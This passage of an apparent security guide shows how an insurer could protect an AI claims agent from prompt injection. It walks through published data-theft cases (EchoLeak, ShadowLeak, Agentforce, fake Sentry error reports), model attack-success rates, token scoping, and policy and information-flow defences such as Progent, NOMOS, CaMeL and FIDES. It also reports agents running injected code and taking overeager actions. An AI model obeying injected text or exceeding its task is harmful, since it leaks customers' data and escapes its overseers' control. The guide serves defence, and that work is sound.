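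Human supervision is also less reliable than the rule requires. According to Willison, a controlled study that Anthropic published in August 2026 replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of 1,053 paid testers refused it. Anthropic also found that Claude Code's users approved about 93 percent of permission requests, but this is weaker evidence because most of those requests may have been harmless. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, and that some background tasks will be hard to fit within the rule.

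### Images and links

In most published cases, researchers demonstrated data theft and the vendor then closed the outgoing channel. The injection often remained possible, so it helps to sort the cases by how the data left.

An image's web address can carry private data out, as happened with the flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app. The security company Aim demonstrated this in Microsoft 365 Copilot with an attack called EchoLeak. An attacker sent the user one e-mail. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could combine the e-mail's instructions with data from the user's files and messages, without the user clicking anything. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 but found further problems in May, so Aim waited for the full fix before publishing in June. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers.

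Willison describes three later demonstrations that also used images.

| Product | Data at risk | Why the request got through | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Sales contacts' e-mail addresses | Salesforce still trusted an expired domain, which the researchers registered | Salesforce corrected the list and limited the links its agent can produce |
| Superhuman, January 2026 | Dozens of e-mails, some financial, legal or medical | The app trusted a Google domain that also hosts forms, which store what they receive | Superhuman issued a fix |
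| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Download links for the user's files | The agent could e-mail its own user without approval, and opening the message loaded the images | None reported |

In the Copilot Cowork case, a rule allowing e-mail only to the user would not have helped, because the message leaked data when the user opened it.

Fixing one channel at a time has not stopped data from being exposed in Agentforce and Copilot. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that customer data in Agentforce was at risk again in September 2026, this time through hostname lookups. In June, Varonis demonstrated a theft of e-mails, security codes and private files through Copilot's search. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the attack needed one click on a malicious link. On 3 December,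 *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways to steal data from Copilot, all of which work without a click.

### The provider's own browsing

In September 2025, the security company Radware published ShadowLeak, an attack it had demonstrated on ChatGPT's deep research feature when connected to a user's Gmail account. A hostile e-mail made the agent put personal data from the inbox into a web address and open it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it did not pass through controls on the user's own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published the attack.

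OpenAI describes a 2025 attack of the same kind, in which an e-mail about a company restructuring told the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside site. The attack worked in half the tests. OpenAI now checks whether a request would send a third party information the assistant obtained in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request.

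Claude's page-fetching tool had a similar gap. It could not open addresses the model had composed, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that the links Claude chose on an attacker's site could spell out what Claude knew about the user. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages.

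### Public repositories

GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents work with code repositories, provided all three parts of the trifecta by itself. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that began with an issue, a problem report anyone can file in a public repository. An agent that read the issue could then copy the contents of the owner's private repositories into a pull request, a proposed change that the public can read.

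Each of these steps is a normal use of the server, so there is no single faulty function to patch. The deployer can prevent the theft by giving the agent a credential that covers only the repository it is working on.

Agents have also exposed data through this channel without any reported attack. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, describes more than 13,000 images that coding agents placed in public repositories, some showing customer records or unreleased features. Willison's test would not flag an agent that has private data and a public outlet but reads only trusted text. The insurer should avoid that combination too, unless something checks what the agent publishes.

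### E-mail and messages

The closest published match to the insurer's agent is a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that the security company Zenity built a replica and sent it one hostile e-mail, and the replica replied with customer data from Salesforce. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* criticises McKinsey for letting any incoming e-mail start the agent, and advises deployers to limit who can start one. An insurer that accepts claims by e-mail can do little to limit who e-mails its agent.

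In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed flaws in Copilot Studio and Agentforce that attackers could exploit through web forms instead of incoming e-mail. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes how text in a form could make either agent e-mail customer or sales records to an attacker. Claw Times reports that Salesforce responded by requiring a person to confirm e-mail actions by default. TechTarget notes the criticism that this undermines the agent's autonomy, but the default does prevent the agent from e-mailing data out unsupervised.

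Microsoft patched its flaw on 15 January, but Claw Times reports that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, describes both flaws as exploited in practice, but the vulnerability record in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists the Microsoft flaw as not exploited. The other accounts describe only Capsule's research, so both are best treated as demonstrations.

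Invariant Labs demonstrated the same risk with a WhatsApp MCP server in April 2025. One version relied on a second, malicious tool, but another needed only a hostile incoming message. The agent then sent the user's contacts to the attacker as a normal WhatsApp message. WhatsApp's encryption offered no protection because the agent had the owner's permission to use the account. A user can block this route by checking the recipient and text of every message before approving it, or by giving the agent read-only access.

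### Error reports that steer coding agents

Sentry, the error-report service in the insurer's inventory, accepts reports sent with a key that is visible in a website's code by design, so anyone can send a false report. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* explains how the security company Tenet exploited this in June 2026. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix an error, the agent read Tenet's false report and ran the suggested code with the developer's privileges. Agents did this even when instructed to ignore such content.

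The code could read everything the developer's account could read and send it over any connection the machine allowed. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, gives Tenet's success rate as 85 percent. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* adds that Tenet identified 2,388 organisations with exposed keys, and that agents at more than 100 companies ran the researchers' test code.

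Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem. The filter may miss a differently worded error report, so a deployer should not give a command shell with access to secrets and the internet to an agent that reads error reports from outside sources.

### How well models resist injection

Models sometimes follow injected instructions, which limits how freely deployers can combine tools. In May 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 percent of the time when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt.

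If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |

An attacker could send the insurer 1,000 e-mails in a year at about 20 a week, among 50,000 genuine claims.

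The assumption of independence is only approximate. At 0.1 percent per attempt, it gives 9.5 percent after 100 attempts, well above the measured 5 to 6 percent. Rounding may explain the gap, since a true rate of 0.055 percent would give 5.4 percent. Or some test scenarios may resist almost every attack, while others have a weakness that many attacks exploit. The insurer's agent is a single scenario, so it could be either kind. An attack message that works once will probably work again until someone notices.

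Newer models have done better. Willison reports on a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, using versions of Claude Code available on 17 July 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where software reviews the agent's actions instead of asking the user. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But the test had only 72 scenarios, and if repeated attempts at a scenario always end the same way, that limit rises to about 4 percent.

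Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from following plausible set-up instructions that install a malicious package. Auto mode would also have blocked only 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study of human approval, though that is far more than the testers blocked.

Past defences have also failed once attackers could adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve, and human attackers in a competition with 500 entrants defeated them all. The paper did not test the 2026 models, but the insurer should still separate the tools, even if it also chooses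 a resistant model, so that a successful injection cannot reach both the customer database and a tool that can send data out.

### Two ways to split the insurer's agent

The insurer's agent has all three parts of the trifecta, several of them more than once.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read claim e-mails | Claimants' messages | Yes | No |
| Look up customers | Yes | Text that customers wrote in earlier claims | No |
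| Search the web and open pages | No | Yes | The query and the page address |
| Run scripts | Any file the script can read | Any file the script can read | Any connection the machine allows |
| Send replies | No | No | Yes |

Even if the agent could send replies only to the claimant, it could still leak a customer's details by putting them in a search query or the address of a web page it requests.

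The insurer could split the work by role, among three agents with separate contexts:

1. A reader opens the e-mail and photographs. It has no database, web access or way to send messages. It fills in a form with fixed fields, such as policy number, type of damage, floor material and area.
2. A price agent receives only the material, searches the web and returns a price per square metre.
3. A claims agent receives the form, the price and the customer's record. It calculates the payment and fills in a standard reply, but never sees the e-mail or the web pages.

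These agents have Meta's pairs A and B, A and C, and B and C, respectively. Ordinary code passes the fields between them and rejects any material that isn't on a list or any number outside a set range. It also checks that the policy number belongs to the sender and leaves customers' free text out of the record.

Anthropic recommends this kind of structured hand-over but warns that if the main agent trusts a sub-agent's output more than an ordinary tool result, an injection can gain that extra trust by passing through the sub-agent. The insurer's form should therefore have no free-text field.

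A hostile e-mail can still make the agent that reads it enter a false floor area, which could lead to an overpayment. OpenAI describes customer-service software that limits refunds even if a caller has deceived the worker. The insurer can cap automatic payments in the same way. A bigger drawback of this split is that unusual claims won't fit the form.

The alternative is to keep one agent and split its work into phases. In the first phase, the agent reads the e-mail and searches for prices without access to the database. The insurer's software then closes every outside connection except the one to the model before it opens the database. The agent drafts a reply, and a clerk reads and sends it.

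This keeps the details of unusual claims but gives less protection. In the first phase, a hostile price page could make the agent put the claimant's own address into its next search. In the second phase, the injected text is still in the context and can influence the draft, so the clerk needs to check each one. At two minutes a draft, checking 50,000 claims a year would take about 1,670 hours. The study of human approval also suggests that a clerk who sees mostly harmless drafts would miss some bad ones.

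The insurer should therefore use the three agents for routine claims and the two-phase agent for claims that don't fit the form. If a tenth of claims don't fit, the clerk reads about 20 drafts per working day instead of 200 and has time to compare each one with the original e-mail.

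## Limiting credentials and checking each tool call

Splitting the insurer's work among three agents limits which tools each agent has, but a single tool can still do too much. Depending on its credential, a mail tool might only send replies to claims, or it might read every mailbox in the company. The insurer can narrow the credential so that the mail service rejects any request except to send those replies. It can also add a policy check, a rule that ordinary code applies to each tool call before the call runs.

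### Tokens, scopes and identity

An agent usually proves its authority with an access token, a string of characters that a service accepts instead of a password. The token has a scope, which lists what it permits, and usually a limited lifetime. Most services accept a token from whoever presents it, so a thief can use it too. The agent's software may also hold a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user to log in again. A thief who steals the refresh token can keep getting new ones after the first access token expires.

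An agent can act as its user, with all the user's permissions, or have its own identity. Anthropic combines these approaches in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The virtual machine gets a narrower token for one session, which Anthropic can revoke without cancelling the user's own access. Anthropic regards whether agents in general should have their own identities as unsettled.

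The insurer should give each of its three agents a separate account. If an agent used a clerk's login, it could open everything the clerk can open, and the logs would not show whether the agent or the clerk had acted. The two-phase agent for unusual claims doesn't need permission to send mail, because a clerk sends its drafts.

### How an MCP server grants access

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies how an agent's software obtains a token for a remote MCP server. It builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use part of an account without learning the password. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the changes in the July 2026 version as refinements. The process has six steps:

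1. The agent's software contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses the request and tells the software where to find its access requirements, ideally with the scopes the request needs.
2. The software looks up the authorization server, which issues the tokens. The MCP server's operator or another company may run it.
3. The software identifies itself and opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. Its request names the MCP server that the token is for.
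4. The user approves, and the authorization server returns a temporary code through the browser.
5. The software exchanges the code for an access token. It also presents a secret that it created before step 3, so that someone who intercepts the code alone cannot use it.
6. The software attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks that the token is meant for that server.

If the agent later needs more access, the MCP server identifies the missing scope and the software requests a new token with both the old and new scopes, so the agent's permissions can keep growing. They may also start out too broad, because software that gets no guidance in step 1 requests every scope the server lists. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns operators not to list every possible scope, but the insurer can't rely on every operator to comply. An authorization server may grant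 fewer scopes than the software requests, so the insurer can use it to limit the scopes granted for its own tools.

The six steps assume that a user is present to approve the request. When software acting on its own behalf lacks a scope, it may either request more access or give up. The insurer should configure its unattended agents to give up and alert an administrator.

Authorization is also optional in MCP, and many servers answer requests that carry no credentials. Local servers that communicate directly with the agent's software don't use MCP's authorization process. They typically take their credentials from settings on the same machine instead. If the agent can run commands there, it may be able to read those credentials.

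### Why one server must not pass on another's token

Suppose a price-comparison server receives a token from the insurer's agent, and the insurer's mail server accepts the same token. The operator of the price server could then send mail as the agent. To prevent this, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token not meant for it and forbids it from forwarding a token it has received to another service. If it needs data from that service, it must obtain a separate token.

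Forwarding a token also weakens other controls. An MCP server may limit how many records an agent can request, but an agent whose token works directly on the database could bypass that limit. The database might also log the request as coming from the wrong program, which would make an investigation harder.

The restriction works only if the authorization server records which MCP server a token is for, and not every authorization server supports this. The insurer can test its set-up by presenting a token issued for one MCP server to another, which should refuse it.

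### Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

A credential broker keeps passwords and tokens out of the agent's prompts by storing them where the agent can't access them. The agent requests an action and refers to the credential only by name. The broker checks the request, attaches the credential, forwards the call and returns the result.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an open-source gateway with such a broker. The gateway runs on a separate machine to which the agent has no credentials, so a deceived agent cannot read or rewrite the gateway's rules. The gateway also requires users to sign their messages cryptographically and links each tool call to the latest signed message. This stops a stranger in a shared chat from posing as the owner. Signing would help the insurer less, because the insurer's agent works unattended on e-mails from customers who have no signing keys. The insurer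 would have to rely on the gateway's rules about what each call may contain.

An agent can bypass a gateway if it has another way to take the same action. Kodathala tested two agent products with their built-in shell, file and web tools still on, and the model used them without ever going through the gateway. The insurer should therefore remove overlapping tools, and have the mail service and database accept calls only from the broker.

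A broker also stores many credentials in one place, which makes it a valuable target. In August 2025, for example, an intruder stole tokens from such a store at Drift.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chatbot that answers visitors on company websites. Many of its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records, and Drift held the tokens for those connections. According to The Record's *Salesloft*, the security firm Mandiant investigated for Drift's owner, Salesloft, and found that an intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June 2025. The intruder later entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and stole customers' tokens.

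From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export data from Salesforce. The intruder then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). On 9 August, the intruder also used tokens from Drift's e-mail connection to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft at first said the theft affected only customers with a Salesforce connection, but on 28 August Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Larsen told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims.

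Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of the attack on its Salesforce account. The intruder first logged in on the evening of 12 August and spent several days learning how the company organised its records. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. Customers had pasted credentials into some of the support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens there and replaced them, but saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

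The intruder could use the stolen tokens from their own machines without deceiving the chatbot's model, so no defence against prompt injection would have made a difference. Three limits on the tokens might have helped.

- **Scope:** Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it. That job probably did not require permission to export the text of every support case.
- **Network address:** Salesforce could have accepted the tokens only from Drift's own servers. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions, though an intruder inside Drift's systems might have been able to work from there.
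- **Lifetime:** Cloudflare began replacing the secrets for its integrations every week. The intruder logged in about four and a half days before the main export, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have fallen between the two about 65 percent of the time. It would have helped only if the intruder could not steal the new token as well.

### Checking a call against rules

A narrow token can still permit the wrong action. For example, the claims agent needs permission to send mail, but the mail service has no information about which customer should receive a particular reply. A policy check can take the intended recipient into account.

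*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design. Code between the agent and its tools intercepts each call and finds the rules for that tool. It compares the call's arguments, such as the recipient or the amount, with the conditions in each rule. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the code blocks any call that matches no rule. A blocked call can end the run, go to a person for a decision, or return an error message so the agent can try another way.

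The insurer could write two rules for its reply tool:

```
RULE 1: FORBID send_reply
        IF recipient != policyholder's address in the database

RULE 2: ALLOW send_reply
        IF text follows an approved template
        AND payment <= €1,000

IF RULE 1 MATCHES: refuse
ELSE IF RULE 2 MATCHES: send
ELSE: refer to a clerk
```

If the agent offers €640 for the oak floor and writes to the policyholder's registered address, the code sends the reply. The code blocks a reply addressed to a stranger and refers an offer of €2,400 to a clerk.

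Now suppose the policyholder is abroad and asks the insurer to send the decision to a daughter who is arranging the repair. The agent makes this call:

```
send_reply(recipient = daughter's address,
           template = "approved claim",
           payment = €640)
```

The call is legitimate, but Rule 1 blocks it because the code cannot distinguish it from a request by someone who has broken into the policyholder's mailbox. Instead of refusing such requests, the insurer could refer them to a clerk, who would phone the policyholder. If 2 percent of the 50,000 claims involved such a request and each phone call took ten minutes, this would take about 167 hours a year.

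The rules also need reliable facts. The code should look up the registered address itself, because a deceived model could supply a false one. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the model's claims. The template also needs fixed fields, because a free-text reply to the right person could contain another customer's details. Catching that in free text would require rules that depend on where the data came from.

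### What policy checks achieve in tests

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks and plants hostile instructions in the material they read. It measures both how often the attacks succeed and how often the agent completes the user's task, because blocking every tool call would stop the attacks but make the agent useless.

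Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, uses a language model to write rules for which tool calls the agent may make for each user request, and to revise them as the agent learns more. An attacker could exploit these revisions to widen the agent's permissions, so a separate program compares the old and new rules mathematically. A revision takes effect at once if it allows no new calls, and otherwise needs approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6 percent of revisions needed approval.

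NOMOS, developed by Yu and colleagues, turns a company's written policy into fixed rules before the agent starts work, and it doesn't call a model to check each action. They compared it with Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same open-weight model for the agent in each case. The table combines their results with Progent's original results. The task-completion figures for the original results come from *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026).

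| Test | Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, all AgentDojo tasks | None | 39.9% | 79.4% | 54.0% |
| | Progent | 1.0% | 76.3% | 61.3% |
| Yu and colleagues, banking only | None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| | Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| | NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

The two tests used different models and tasks, so results can be compared only within each test. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is much easier to deceive than current models. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8 percent of the time even without Progent, and 0.5 percent with it. In their main test, they also automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to simulate a careless user. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Many of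 the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

Yu and colleagues compared their own system, NOMOS, with a competitor's, Progent, on only 16 banking tasks. The difference between the two systems on tasks without an attack could be due to chance. Their explanation of Progent's failures is more useful than the overall score. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks against Progent occurred when the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. Progent derived its rules from that request, so it had no account number to restrict the payment to. NOMOS had a fixed rule that permitted payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before.

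That rule also blocked a legitimate payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill. Kodathala found the same problem in a smaller banking test, where the gateway blocked all seven calls that would have benefited an attacker but also blocked one genuine first payment to a new recipient. In 8 of 288 test runs, the NOMOS rule allowed the agent to send an injected payment to the wrong recipient because the user had paid that recipient before.

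Crude rules can reduce task completion much more. *CT0* (2026) tested a fixed text-matching filter that stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent then completed 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without the filter. A language-model guard let 2 attacks through and reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 23 to 22 out of 32.

Missing rules are another weakness. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work. The attack still succeeded in 18 of 609 task-attack pairs, four of them because the policy did not forbid a particular combination of actions.

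### Writing the rules

A company can ask a language model to turn its written policy into rules, but must check the result. Yu and colleagues found structural faults in 37 percent of the candidate rules for an airline's customer service and 13 percent of those for a shop's. One policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two the agent needed to identify the customer.

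NOMOS finds such faults by comparing each rule with the tools' definitions. It also replays recorded work from an unprotected agent to see what the rules would have blocked. In development, the replay exposed a rule that refused 95.9 percent of one tool's calls in successful runs. The insurer can do the same with its fictitious claims, which should include unusual but legitimate ones such as the request from abroad.

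Well-tested rules can also stop mistakes that involve no attacker. In the airline test, 66.3 percent of the unprotected agent's calls to change a booking or other record broke the airline's policy. NOMOS reduced that to 2.6 percent. The first figure falls to 36.8 percent on a more lenient reading of a requirement to confirm changes with the customer.

A deployer can build on existing software. Progent works as a library inside agents made with the LangChain or OpenAI Agents SDK toolkits, or as a proxy in front of MCP servers. The proxy is easier to add but cannot check an agent's built-in tools. Kodathala's gateway accepts calls through MCP or ordinary web requests. A deployer can also write access rules in a general language such as Cedar. Shi and colleagues consider such languages poorly suited to agents whose tasks change constantly, but the insurer's agent does the same job every day.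 A short set of fixed rules that a colleague can read and test should suit it better than rules a model writes for each claim.

### Approval by people and by models

Some calls need judgement that a rule cannot provide, but asking a person about every call is a poor solution. Claude Code's users approved 93 percent of requests and became less attentive as the requests accumulated. Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can work for a long programming task, where many mistakes are reversible, but it comes too late if the agent has already e-mailed a customer's record to a stranger.

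According to Anthropic, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83 percent of overeager actions, in which the agent exceeds what the user asked for, and blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands. If the same rates applied to the insurer's agents, which make about 250,000 tool calls a year, the reviewer would wrongly block about 1,000 calls a year and miss about one overeager action in six. Anthropic therefore recommends using auto mode inside a sandbox, not in place of one.

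People do better when they have fewer and clearer decisions to make. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, a person reviewed the initial rules and every request to widen them, and no attack succeeded. But that person's job was to look for inappropriate permissions, so the result may not carry over to a busy claims department. The insurer should let code settle routine cases and refer only exceptions to a clerk. For each exception, the clerk should see the actual recipient, amount and text from the intercepted call, because a deceived model could write a misleading summary.

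### The insurer's permissions

With these limits in place, a broker might hold all the credentials for the routine claims process, and the insurer's own software would request a new token for each claim.

| Tool | What the token permits | What code checks on each call |
|---|---|---|
| Read claim e-mail | Reading the claims mailbox | The message belongs to the current claim |
| Search for prices | Searching the web | The query contains only a material from the approved list |
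| Look up customer | Reading selected fields, without date of birth | The policy belongs to the sender; no more than 50 lookups an hour |
| Send reply | Sending from the claims address | Rules 1 and 2 |

The limit of 50 lookups an hour is about twice the normal rate, since 50,000 claims a year is roughly 25 per working hour. If the insurer has 500,000 customers, even an intruder who controlled the agent and defeated the check on the sender would need more than a year to copy every record. Both the broker and the database have to enforce the limit, or someone who stole the token could ignore it.

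## Tracking sensitive data through the agent's work

The insurer's policy check can compare a reply's recipient with the database, but it can't determine whether a sentence in the reply came from this customer's record, another customer's record or a web page. With information-flow control, software labels each piece of data by sensitivity and origin, carries the labels along as the agent works, and refuses any tool call that would break the rules attached to them.

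### Two labels and one condition

The method needs two labels, which *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces to older security models. A confidentiality label records how sensitive the data is. Under the Bell–LaPadula model of 1973, sensitive data may not flow to a destination that lacks the authority to receive it. An integrity label records how far the insurer can trust the data. Under the Biba model of 1977, untrusted data may not influence an action that requires trusted input. An agent needs the confidentiality label to limit leaks and the integrity label to limit what an injected instruction can do.

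Let C(x) be the confidentiality level of x and I(x) its integrity level. Data may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

C(*s*) ≤ C(*d*) and I(*d*) ≤ I(*s*).

The destination must be cleared for the data's level of sensitivity, and the data must be at least as trustworthy as the destination requires.

When the agent mixes two pieces of data, *a* and *b*, the result takes the stricter label on each side:

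C(mix) = max(C(*a*), C(*b*)) and I(mix) = min(I(*a*), I(*b*)).

A summary of a secret file and an anonymous web page is therefore both secret and untrusted.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that most systems use only two levels of confidentiality, public and secret, and two levels of trust, trusted and untrusted. The insurer needs finer confidentiality labels, because a customer's record is secret from other customers but not from that customer. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues instead label data with a list of permitted readers. When data with different lists is combined, only people on both lists may read the result, and the agent may send a message only if every recipient is on the message's list.

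### One claim with labels

In the claim for the oak floor, the agent looks up the customer, opens a page of repair prices and drafts a reply that uses both.

| Data | Who may read it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Customer record | The insurer and this customer | Trusted |
| Price page | Anyone | Untrusted |
| Draft reply | The insurer and this customer | Untrusted |

If the mail tool required every part of a call to be trusted, it would block this draft even when the agent addressed it to the customer. Costa and colleagues therefore let each part have its own requirement. The decision to send and the recipient's address must be trusted, but the text may draw on untrusted material. The reply to the customer passes because the address comes from the insurer's database and the customer is allowed to read everything in the draft.

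Suppose the price page contains an instruction to send the draft to an address printed there. The software refuses to send it because the address is untrusted and because its owner is not on the draft's list of readers. The second reason would still block the message if the attacker had got the address into the insurer's database.

A strict integrity rule would block the payment, because the €640 depends on a price from an untrusted page. The insurer can allow it through endorsement, which means deliberately raising the price's integrity after ordinary code has checked that it falls within a set range. The matching step for confidentiality is declassification, which lets more people read the data. In the earlier case of the policyholder abroad, the clerk who confirms the request could add the daughter to the list of readers.

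Labels can also stop the agent from revealing one customer's details to another, a mistake the insurer's earlier rules would miss. Suppose the burst pipe also flooded a neighbour insured by the same company, and the agent looks up both customers' records before writing a draft. Only the insurer is on both records' lists, so the software won't send the draft to either customer. However, it also blocks harmless drafts that mention neither record.

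None of this limits what the inference provider receives. Costa and colleagues assume that attackers can't see prompts or responses, so their example policies check only tool calls. Their design also allows a check before each request to the model. The insurer could treat the provider as a destination with its own permissions and use this check to keep bank account numbers out of prompts.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

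CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, combines labels with a separation between planning and reading. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives only the trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The plan fixes which tools to call and how data passes between them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and calls the tools.
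3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns the fact in a fixed form, such as an e-mail address.
4. The interpreter stores each value with "capabilities", tags that record where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

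The planning model never reads the untrusted text, so instructions injected into an e-mail cannot add a step to the plan. They can still make the quarantined model return a false value, such as the attacker's address in place of the customer's. The policy for sending mail can then use the tags to reject an address that came from an untrusted source.

The insurer would have to adapt the first step, because CaMeL treats the opening request as trusted and the insurer's agent starts work when a stranger's e-mail arrives. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the first prompt as one of the system's three main gaps. The planning model should therefore work from the insurer's own standing instruction and treat the e-mail as data. Since that instruction is the same for every routine claim, a developer could review one plan and reuse it.

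Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. The check can enforce rules about order, such as requiring an approval before a particular action, and it keeps the agent from starting work that a policy would stop near the end. If a plan contains loops, the check has to consider some runs that could never occur, so it may reject some safe plans.

### FIDES: hiding only what would restrict the agent

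A fixed plan suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose its next step after each tool result.

Once untrusted text enters the model's context, every later decision depends on it and becomes untrusted too. FIDES therefore compares each tool result's label with the context's label. If adding the result would make the context's label stricter, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to a tool, and the software fills in the content and checks its label.

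Sometimes the model needs information from the hidden text to choose the next step. It can then query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. For example, the query could be whether a claim e-mail reports water damage, with only yes or no accepted. The answer is still untrusted, but it carries a single bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. A policy may allow the agent to act on such an answer but not on free text from the same e-mail.

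### What the labels cost on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o to test FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used in the tests of policy checks. They combined its 97 user tasks with 36 attack goals. Against an ordinary agent without checks, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES and its policies, the benchmark counted three successes, but the researchers reviewed them by hand and judged that none was real. For instance, the benchmark had counted attacks in which the policy had blocked the harmful call.

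The checks also stopped legitimate work. This table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, labels enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, labels enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Enforcing labels on an ordinary agent cut its average completion rate across the four groups from 84 to 42 percent, and FIDES recovered only 8 of those lost points. Part of the remaining loss came from the model, which often confused variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

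CaMeL shows a similar loss in tests by developers of competing systems. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL's published code, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, which uses rules without data labels, completed 59, though at least 20 attacks succeeded against it. In the banking tasks that Garby, Gordon and Sands ran for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished and completed 18 of 48 task runs, about half as many as with its policies off. Both tests required adapting CaMeL to new models or software, so they may understate what its own developers could achieve.

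A careful deployer would want to refuse some of the lost tasks. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow any instructions in it, so an attacker who can edit the file controls the agent. Completing every task on AgentDojo is therefore not a sensible goal for a secure system.

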